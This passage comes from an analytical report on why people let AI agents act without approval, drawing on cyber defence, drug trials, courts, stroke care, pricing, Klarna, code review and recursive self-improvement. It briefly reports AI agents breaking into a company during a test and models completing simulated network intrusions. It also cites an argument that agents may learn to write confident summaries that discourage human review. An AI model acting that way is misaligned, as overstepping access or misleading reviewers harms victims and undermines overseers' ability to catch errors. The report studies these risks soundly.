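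Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to verify the account. If it is accurate, the attackers gained mostly in volume. Each of their approvals held up one intrusion while the AI could carry on with the others, so they had little reason to give up control of the important steps. (AI systems have also attacked outsiders without any criminal in charge, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.)

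The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how far advanced AI models can get without help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In May it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every few months, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

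The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that a model can link many steps together, but not that it can do so before an alert security team stops it. An AI intruder that sets off many alarms might even be easier to stop, if the response is quick.

AI helps defenders with the slow parts of their work too. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and wrote acceptable patches for most of them. Each task cost about $152 on average. But a company that receives a patch in minutes may still take weeks to test and install it, and programmers may want to read AI-written code first.

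Cyber defence is probably the clearest civilian example, outside trading, of people having a reason to delegate decisions because an opponent is fast. Power-grid relays have to act much faster, but their deadlines are set by physics, and engineers decided long ago what the relays may do. In cyber defence, a company can have less time to respond because an attacker bought better software, so it has good reason to let programs block traffic, suspend accounts and isolate computers. The main reason to automate patching is the number of flaws rather than speed, since a company can usually spare an hour to try a patch on a few machines.

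Organisations will face the hardest decisions if AI intruders can regularly reach a bank's payment system or a hospital's patient records within a minute or two. Shutting those systems down automatically would be dangerous, but waiting for a person to approve it might take too long. Organisations can face this choice less often by dividing up their networks and limiting what each account can reach, so that a stolen password gives access to less. Unit 42 found preventable gaps of this general kind in more than 90% of the incidents it investigated, and people can close them before an attack begins.

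## Work in which faster answers add little

Most work, unlike cyber defense, has no intruder to make minutes matter, so a machine's quick answer may be worth little. Another step may take most of the time, or nobody may be able to use the answer before a fixed date. In some decisions, people want the deliberation itself.

### Designing a drug and testing it

On 11 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Two days later, the American company Moderna and government scientists settled the design of a vaccine. They could do it quickly because researchers had studied related viruses for years. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled. If a computer had designed it in two seconds instead of two days, the project would have been less than 1% shorter.

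The rest went quickly by the usual standards, mainly because governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and because companies prepared each trial before the previous one had finished. But the main trial still needed about 30,000 volunteers, two doses four weeks apart, and then enough infections to compare the groups.

Ordinary drugs take longer to design. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical times for each stage.

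| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1 year |
| Clinical trials | 6.5 years |
| Applying for approval and launching the drug | 1.5 years |

Software can shorten the first stage considerably. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target for a lung disease to a molecule ready for safety tests. If 18 months replaced the 4.5 years and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 13.5 years to 10.5, which patients would notice. But much of those 18 months is spent making and testing molecules in a laboratory. Cutting the computer's part from a week to an hour would take only a week off the remaining 10.5 years. Amdahl's law applies here too, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts has made a related point about tasks that aren't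 limited by thinking time.

Insilico announced its molecule in February 2021. More than four years later, it published the results of a trial in 71 patients, who had taken the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Larger trials were still to come.

In drug development, choosing a better molecule is worth far more than choosing one sooner. By Paul's figures, only about 12% of drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market, and the middle phase has the lowest pass rate, at 34%. If software could choose molecules so well that 50% passed that phase, the overall figure would rise to about 17%, so a company would gladly let such a program run for an extra month.

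The long testing of new drugs also makes it fairly safe to let software propose molecules without anyone approving each one, because a bad molecule can fail in a test tube, an animal or a small trial long before it reaches pharmacies.

### Dates that nobody can bring forward

An instant count would not have let the winner of the 2024 US presidential election take office any sooner. Americans voted on 5 November, and news organisations had called the result by the next morning, but the Constitution set the start of the new term at 20 January, 75 days later.

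Counting votes quickly is still useful, because rumours can spread during a long count. Speed also matters when the work might miss a deadline. In 2000 the US Supreme Court ended a recount of Florida's presidential votes on the evening of 12 December, ruling that no lawful recount could finish by that day's deadline. Faster counting might have helped, although the two sides had spent much of the previous five weeks arguing about whether and how to count.

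People often create this kind of hurry themselves by starting late. In a 2026 report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic found that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. May is a low point, since most people have filed by then, but the rush is still clear. Someone who starts her tax return on the last evening needs answers that night, but she gains almost nothing if they take one second instead of thirty.

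### Why a court holds a hearing

In England and Wales, a small claim, such as a dispute over a builder's bill, took about 50 weeks on average to reach a hearing in early 2025. Software that sorted documents or found free courtrooms might shorten that wait somewhat, which would help nearly everyone. The hearing itself may last only an hour or two, so cutting it to ten seconds would save very little time and would remove much of what people go to court for.

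In a court hearing, each side puts its case and answers the other's. The judge then gives reasons, so the loser can see which argument failed and decide whether to appeal. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a "fair and public hearing" and one "within a reasonable time", so the law treats delay as a wrong but does not count the hearing itself as delay.

People seem to value being heard even when it can't change the result. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a target for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

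In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans about imaginary cases. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI ones, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. People who had just lost a real case might respond differently. If the results are right, a court might one day delegate some judgments to AI without losing all its legitimacy. Speed would be a poor reason to do so, because the AI judge would still have to hold a hearing.

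People accept much less in disputes over small sums. By one common estimate, eBay has handled about 60 million disputes a year, most without staff. A buyer whose $20 parcel never came mostly wants the $20 back. eBay uses software because there are so many disputes, and few need an answer within seconds.

### Stroke alerts

In medicine, minutes can matter a great deal even when doctors still make the decision. In some of the worst strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can often remove the clot through a thin tube inserted at the groin, an operation called thrombectomy, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits.

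Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that checks scans for clots in the brain's large arteries. It took less than five minutes on average, then alerted the stroke team on their phones, where they could view the images and message each other as a group. Four Houston-area hospitals switched it on at different times, in a mostly random order, which helped the researchers separate its effect from other improvements.

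Among 243 patients, the software cut the time from arrival to the start of the operation by about 11 minutes (plausible range 4 to 18), from a typical 100 minutes. After 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the software in use could live independently, compared with 32% of the others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Despite that result, the 11 minutes may still have helped some patients. In 2016, Jeffrey Saver and colleagues pooled five earlier trials and estimated that, among patients whose blood flow doctors restored, treatment 15 minutes sooner would leave about 25 more in every 1,000 independent. At that rate, 11 minutes would help about 18 in 1,000, a difference so small that a trial would need roughly 20,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting it.

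The death rate fell from 31% to 13%, far more than saving 11 minutes could explain. Patients treated while the software was in use had somewhat fewer clots in the main artery to the brain and fewer serious bleeds. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues think these differences may have contributed to the fall in deaths, but neither was statistically significant.

Doctors, not the software, chose the treatment after checking the images. It's unclear how much of the saving came from detecting the clot quickly and how much from putting everyone in one conversation.

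Later research suggests that faster analysis of the scan accounts for only a small part of the gain. Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, studied 970 patients around Gothenburg, Sweden, before and after hospitals introduced a similar tool. The typical time from first scan to operation fell from 47 minutes to 35, but the maps of blood flow in the brain that the tool produces automatically became available only about one minute sooner. The other 11 minutes came from later steps, perhaps because on-call specialists could see the images wherever they were and needed fewer phone calls. Most of the improvement was at smaller hospitals that send patients to the main one. Patients' outcomes didn't change significantly, and without a comparison group the researchers can't be certain that the tool caused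 the reduction in time.

*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 265 patients whom two local hospitals in Catalonia sent to a specialist centre before or after the hospitals adopted AI software. Staff took about an hour to request the transfer in both periods, so that decision got no faster. Patients reached the operation about 31 minutes sooner after the software was adopted, apparently because the local hospitals did more of the detailed scans. The share of patients scanned this way locally rose from 28% to 81%, so the specialist centre repeated fewer scans. Disability after 90 days was about the same.

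Neurologists kept the final say over transfers, and the results support that choice. Among the transferred patients whom the software rated as likely to have a large clot on a basic scan, 66% had the operation. The other third weren't all mistakes, since a clot can dissolve on the way. But sending every such patient straight to surgery would have meant operating on many people whom doctors decided not to treat. A doctor can check a scan in minutes, and a needless operation inside the brain's arteries can cause another stroke.

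### What buyers pay for faster AI

AI companies sell the same model at different speeds, so their price lists give a rough idea of what a quicker answer is worth to customers. The table gives prices per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. The OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing* in September 2026. Those for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's August rate card and from *Fast mode*, in its developer documentation.

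| Service | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch (delayed) | $25 | $10 | $12.50 |
| Standard | $50 | $20 | $25 |
| Fast | $100 | $40 | $50 |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, each step up in speed doubles the price. OpenAI's batch service processes a group of requests over 24 hours. OpenAI also sells "flex" service at the batch price, which is slower than standard and sometimes unavailable. Its fast mode, called priority processing until July 2026, runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. Anthropic promises the same increase for Opus 5, though the first word doesn't arrive any sooner. Anthropic also sells a priority tier, which requires a commitment and can't be combined with fast mode.

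Suppose a programmer asks Opus 5 to read 100,000 tokens of code and write 30,000. At an invented standard speed of 50 tokens a second, the writing takes ten minutes. At 2.5 times that speed, it takes four. Input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, so the job costs $1.25 at standard speed and $2.50 in fast mode. If T is the standard time and C the cost of the job, the price of each hour saved is

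$$\frac{C_{\text{fast}}-C_{\text{standard}}}{T\,(1-1/2.5)}=\frac{\$1.25}{0.1\ \text{hours}}=\$12.50$$

| Service | Time | Cost of the job | Price per hour saved over the slower service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | up to 24 hours | $0.63 | |
| Standard | 10 minutes | $1.25 | about 3 cents |
| Fast | 4 minutes | $2.50 | $12.50 |

The figure of 3 cents applies if the batch takes the full day. If it came back after an hour, the figure would be 75 cents, still much less than $12.50.

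A programmer who earns $60 an hour and watches the screen while she waits loses $6 in those six minutes, so fast mode is a bargain. If she has gone to lunch, she gains nothing from it. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, similarly recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes, and standard speed for "long autonomous tasks where speed matters less". In coding, then, speed is worth most while a person is closely involved, and less once she has handed over the task. In high-frequency trading and missile defence, by contrast, people handed over the decisions because they needed speed.

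Usage figures loosely fit this pattern. Anthropic reports that people delegate more in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. They also use Opus, its more capable and expensive line of models, in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of conversations in the other products. People who hand over longer jobs seem willing to pay for better work, but subscription plans and default settings also affect which model they use.

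Prices are a weak measure of demand because they also reflect costs. Generating text quickly usually means giving each customer a larger share of a chip, and delayed work can run on chips that would otherwise be idle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that when Anthropic introduced fast mode for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it charged six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold increase in speed. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* still listed that price in May. At that price, each hour saved in the example above would have cost $62.50 instead of $12.50. Cheaper computing, spare capacity or competition from OpenAI are likelier reasons for the drop by autumn than a fivefold fall in programmers' impatience.

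The price lists also don't show how much work customers buy at each speed. Some customers would pay ten times the standard rate if they had to, but the lists don't show how many.

Cheap, slow work can still be fully automatic. A retailer could send a million product reviews to a model overnight at half price and let it delete the ones it judges abusive without anyone looking. Blog posts are a milder example. Anthropic found that people typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth to produce one in its chat and office products, but typically gave only one instruction to produce one in Claude Code. Few blog posts are so urgent that the writer has no time to comment on a draft, so people delegated them for convenience.

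### Klarna's customer service

Speed seems like it should matter in customer service, since people dislike waiting for help. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant had cut the time to resolve a customer's problem from 11 minutes to less than two. It also said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and would add $40 million to its profits that year.

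If each of those conversations would otherwise have taken 11 minutes, the assistant saved customers about 345,000 hours in a month. The true figure is probably lower, because the assistant may have taken the easier questions, which people also answer faster. The $40 million came largely from needing fewer staff, so Klarna would have had a strong reason to use the assistant even if it were no faster than a person.

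In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna's early figures had shown little sign of this. The company had said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. But an average can look good while a minority of customers with unusual problems get quick answers that don't help. A customer whose refund has gone to the wrong account would probably rather spend 11 minutes with someone who can trace it than two minutes with a program that explains the refund policy. Klarna hasn't published enough detail to show whether cases like that were the problem.

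Klarna kept the assistant, and in late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than at launch.

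## Software and office agents that wait for people

Klarna's assistant shortened the wait for customers, but in software and office work, an AI agent now often finishes its part of a job within a minute, then waits for somebody to read the result and answer. This delay gives people a reason to let an agent proceed without their approval, even if they face no fast-moving rival.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that they can share. A similar limit applies to any process with several steps. If one step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

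$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose a job takes five hours, and an agent works for one of them and waits for a person for the other four.

| Change | New length of the job | Whole job faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works twice as fast | 4.5 hours | 1.11 times |
| Agent works infinitely fast | 4 hours | 1.25 times |
| Person answers twice as fast | 3 hours | 1.67 times |
| No waiting at all | 1 hour | 5 times |

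If an agent works for one hour of a five-hour task and waits for people for the other four, paying double for a mode that runs 2.5 times as fast would save only 36 minutes. Removing the waiting would save four hours and make the task five times as fast. If the agent were slower and needed four hours of work, removing the same wait would only double the speed. So as agents get faster, people have more to gain by leaving the process, even though they take no longer to answer than before.

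The assumption that waiting takes up 80% of the time comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own workforce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* explains that they wait for instructions, decisions and feedback as well as approvals. An agent is also waiting when someone leaves a session open over lunch, so part of the 80% may have little to do with oversight.

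Dropping approval alone might therefore save much less than four hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify the reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to consult its user. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. If all stops led to equally long waits, skipping those 11% would make the five-hour job only about 1.1 times as fast. This is a rough guess, because the sample covered Anthropic's customers instead of its staff, and the list apparently leaves out the routine permission requests that Claude Code makes before individual actions. To remove the other waits, users would have to let the agent choose the approach and guess what vague requests meant, which would hand over much more of the decision-making.

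A person's answers also improve the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an analysis of a million conversations and a million automated requests from November 2025. In the automated requests, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Anthropic estimated that success in conversations would not fall below 50% until tasks reached around 19 hours. The researchers attribute the difference to the back-and-forth, which lets people correct mistakes, although people may also bring different tasks to a conversation.

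Suppose unattended runs succeed 45% of the time, attended runs always succeed, and a person can repeat a failed run. The average job then takes about 2.2 attempts, so removing the waiting makes it about 2.25 times as fast instead of five times. Somebody also has to spend time finding out which runs failed.

### One person with many agents

An idle agent doesn't necessarily delay anything. In a hypothetical example, an agent works for two minutes, then needs two minutes of a programmer's attention before it can continue. The waiting time in the table includes the two minutes she spends on that agent.

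| Agents running | Rounds of work per hour | Time each agent spends waiting | Time to finish a six-round task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50% | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 30 | 50% | 24 minutes |
| 5 | 30 | 80% | 60 minutes |

The programmer spends half her time waiting when she uses one agent. Adding a second keeps her busy all the time and doubles the output. Three more agents would only make each agent wait longer for her, because she has no attention left. Faster agents wouldn't help either. But if the agents asked her half as many questions, all five could do 60 rounds an hour between them. She gains by delegating because her attention is scarce, and it doesn't matter that the agents are idle for most of the day.

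Each task takes longer with five agents, which matters if someone else needs one urgently. She can answer the agent working on that task first, if she knows which one it is. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared agents to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein also points out that the company's report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle session usually costs little, since AI companies mostly charge for the text a model reads and writes.

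Some people already work with about as many agents as they can manage. Aditya Malani, who runs a software business alone in Bengaluru, usually has one agent building a feature while another researches the next, according to Mint's *The fully AI workflow*. He says the hard part is reviewing the results and deciding what to use.

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hochstein reports an estimate that, at 250 words a minute, engineers and researchers would each need 424 hours a week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who read for a full 40-hour week would skip more than 90% of it, though nobody needs to read it all, since much of it is intermediate work.

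Employees have responded by managing their agents more, for example by having one agent sort other agents' requests or review their work. Business Today reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic is an unusual workplace and sells the product it is describing, so these figures are better evidence of what is possible than of what most offices do.

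### How much approval people give up

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve individual actions, such as changing a file or running a command, but they can switch this off. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%, though most sessions still included some manual approval. Some of the increase may come from users finding the setting, and people who keep using a coding agent for that long may have trusted it more from the start.

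Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from a user's message until the agent next stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, which in this report's terms is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of how closely people watch. When Anthropic had Claude sort them by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study counted interruptions but not the mistakes people failed to notice.

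The median unattended run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from less than 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users joined. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so people's habits and growing trust probably explain part of it.

Anthropic's staff showed a similar trend earlier. In 2025, the number of actions Claude Code took in a row without their input rose from about 10 to about 20. But when Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August, they typically said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

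Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and put average use at 20 hours a week. At that rate, people quickly gain the experience that goes with more automatic approval.

The autonomy study also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 80% of the actions came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which may have too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

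Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if every action had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one.

The low share also means that Ghanem's test of reversibility, which he proposed for cyber defence, would take little of people's time. If agents needed approval only for irreversible actions, someone whose agents took 1,000 actions a day would have about eight to approve and could spend a few minutes on each. Software would have to identify those actions reliably, which may be hard when an ordinary-looking command deletes the only copy of a file.

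### Twice as much code to review

Programmers have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes when they review its finished work. On most teams, programmers propose changes to the software as pull requests, which a colleague reads before they become part of the software. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

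He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that increase was a general rise across the company. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised each developer's output by about 50%.

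The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests reviewed by people grew roughly 2.4-fold.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
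|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were still reviewing and commented on more pull requests than before, but most of the extra work went through without a comment or without any human reviewer. Reviewers also had more to read in each pull request, because the typical one had grown from 35 lines to 61.

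He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written pull requests didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes within two weeks. These measures would miss problems that take months to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

The company could have hired more reviewers or set a lower target. Its target counted accepted changes regardless of how carefully anyone had read them. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes. Nothing in the study suggests that a rival's quick reactions forced these choices.

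Other evidence on review is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source software, 79% of accepted pull requests written by people with AI received no comment or review from anyone else. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which analysed code from 224 organisations, found a much smaller difference between work done with AI and other work. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it.

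That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so colleagues were already reviewing less of their work.

### Approval fatigue and lost skills

Suppose an agent asks a programmer for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do serious damage if approved. She sees about one dangerous request in a five-day week. At ten seconds per request, she spends more than half an hour a day on them, almost all of it approving harmless actions. She soon learns that clicking "yes" is nearly always right, and she may no longer be reading the requests by the time the dangerous one arrives.

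Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue. They argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising, because it wears down their attention and gives them less practice at the work itself. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and some of its evidence about coding agents comes from developers' own accounts. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

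Researchers have measured fatigue better in medicine. A 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further. But clinicians didn't become less responsive to a new type of reminder merely because months had passed. If people respond to agents' requests in the same way, cutting repetitive ones should help them pay attention to the rest.

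The idea that automation erodes skill goes back at least to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. A machine that handles routine cases leaves the operator with the rare, difficult ones, but takes away the practice she needs to handle them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared periods before and after the AI arrived, so something else may have changed too. Even so, the colonoscopy study is more relevant here than another study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, which found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. The essay study concerns a single kind of task and provides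 little evidence about whether people can still review code.

People may adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. They add that the problem could reinforce itself if developers train agents to win approval and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, because the agents may then learn to produce confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

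Anthropic warns that requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer and better requests, for instance by letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all of it. The two differ on how much to trust a person who monitors the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic takes the higher rate of interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect monitoring to weaken over time as well.

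Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches, which could help settle this. If experienced users who approve everything automatically still caught most of the errors, that would support Anthropic's reading. They also suggest regular work without AI, breaks, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. People may dislike some of these measures, and all of them take up time the agents were supposed to save.

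### Four reasons to let an agent run

People might stop approving an agent's actions to save attention, to run several agents at once, to get work done while they sleep, or because the agent must react faster than they can. Only the last reason depends on a fast response. The usage data help distinguish some of these motives.

| Motive | What would be good evidence for it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
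| Saving attention | people approve automatically even with one agent running | automatic approval rises with experience |
| Running many tasks at once | people approve automatically more often as they add agents | at Anthropic, interactive agents work six times as many hours as employees |
| Working while people are away | long runs begin at the end of the day | in interactive use, only about one turn in a thousand lasts 45 minutes |
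| Quick reaction | an answer loses its value within seconds | at Anthropic, sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for people |

Quick reaction is the easiest to rule out as the main motive in these sessions, because employees would hardly leave an agent waiting for most of the session if its work lost its value within seconds. Anthropic's autonomy study found a few uses where reaction time might matter, such as automated cryptocurrency trading, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also found agents that monitored computer systems for problems, where constant attention may matter more than speed.

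Saving attention and running many tasks are much harder to separate as motives. A programmer running five agents has less attention for each, so both motives push her towards automatic approval. The autonomy study doesn't report how many agents each person was running at the time. Anthropic could learn more by comparing each person's settings on days when they ran one agent with days when they ran several.

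Agents probably work while people are away more often than the table suggests, because the figures on turn length leave out agents that run without an interactive session. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied about 200 employees of a technology company, heard that people often sent a "quick last prompt" before a break. Anthropic (2026) now samples its usage data hour by hour, which could reveal work that continues overnight. But an hourly count wouldn't show whether someone had turned off approval so they could sleep or had turned it off months earlier to avoid interruptions.

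### Software and other office work

Much of what people delegate to agents is software work. In Anthropic's autonomy study, it made up nearly half of the actions by agents that other companies had built, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The sample probably exaggerates the difference, because a coding agent takes many small actions to finish one job.

In a separate study, Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Actual use was much lower. TechInformed reports that Claude covered only 33% of the computing and mathematical tasks, though coverage reached 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry staff. The coverage measure gives more weight to automated use than to use that assists someone, so it gives some indication of how much people delegate,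 but it doesn't show whether a person checked the result.

Programmers can delegate more easily because they can run tests on a change they haven't read, compare it with the previous version and usually undo it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it. For example, a lawyer who wants to know whether a contract protects her client usually has to read it. Hochstein reports an estimate that Anthropic's legal, policy and trust staff would need 26 hours a week to read everything their agents wrote, and its finance and accounting staff would need 43.

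Christopher's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey of 6,000 people who work with computers. They estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours checking its work, fixing mistakes and trying again. The AI company Glean sponsors the institute behind the survey, and people often misjudge how much time they save.

In the same survey, 41% said they sometimes handed in AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. They still formally made the final decision to hand it in, but had given up much of the judgment behind it.

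## AI companies' own research

Companies that build AI models delegate much the same coding and office work to AI as other companies do, but they have an extra reason to hurry. If a better model helps its makers build the next one sooner, an early lead could become more valuable over time. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and trains its own successor without human help.

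A trading firm can win the whole race by being a microsecond ahead, but an AI company that is three months behind can still sell its models and copy some of what the leader did. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about his essay.

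Suppose one company follows the same path as another, three months behind, and progress speeds up for both. Once the pace has doubled, three months contain as much progress as six used to, so the gap in ability grows even though the gap in time stays the same. The gap in time might grow too, if the leader used its better models to win customers and then bought chips that its rival couldn't afford. AI companies expect an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

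So months can matter here for roughly the same reason microseconds matter in trading, since a rival may get there first. The danger for the company is that people hold up every model for weeks, which is a problem of turnaround. Answering an agent a minute late would not lose it a lead of months.

### When the loop sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company hired nobody and added no chips.

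They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a company learns to train an equally good model with less computing power. It has roughly tripled each year, but so has research effort, which includes both people and chips. On that record, a company whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs about twice the research effort to keep up the same pace. Doubling the efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. If those 4.5 points make research more than twice as productive, the better model supplies all the extra effort and progress accelerates by itself. In symbols, the condition is

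$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here g_A and g_R are the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, and their ratio is about 1. The last term, about 6.5, is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. The middle term is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point, and it has to be at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, an increase of 4.5 points makes research about 1.5 times as productive, which isn't enough.

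The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is probably too high, so the true average may be below 9%. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and the recent figure could be much higher than the average since early 2025.

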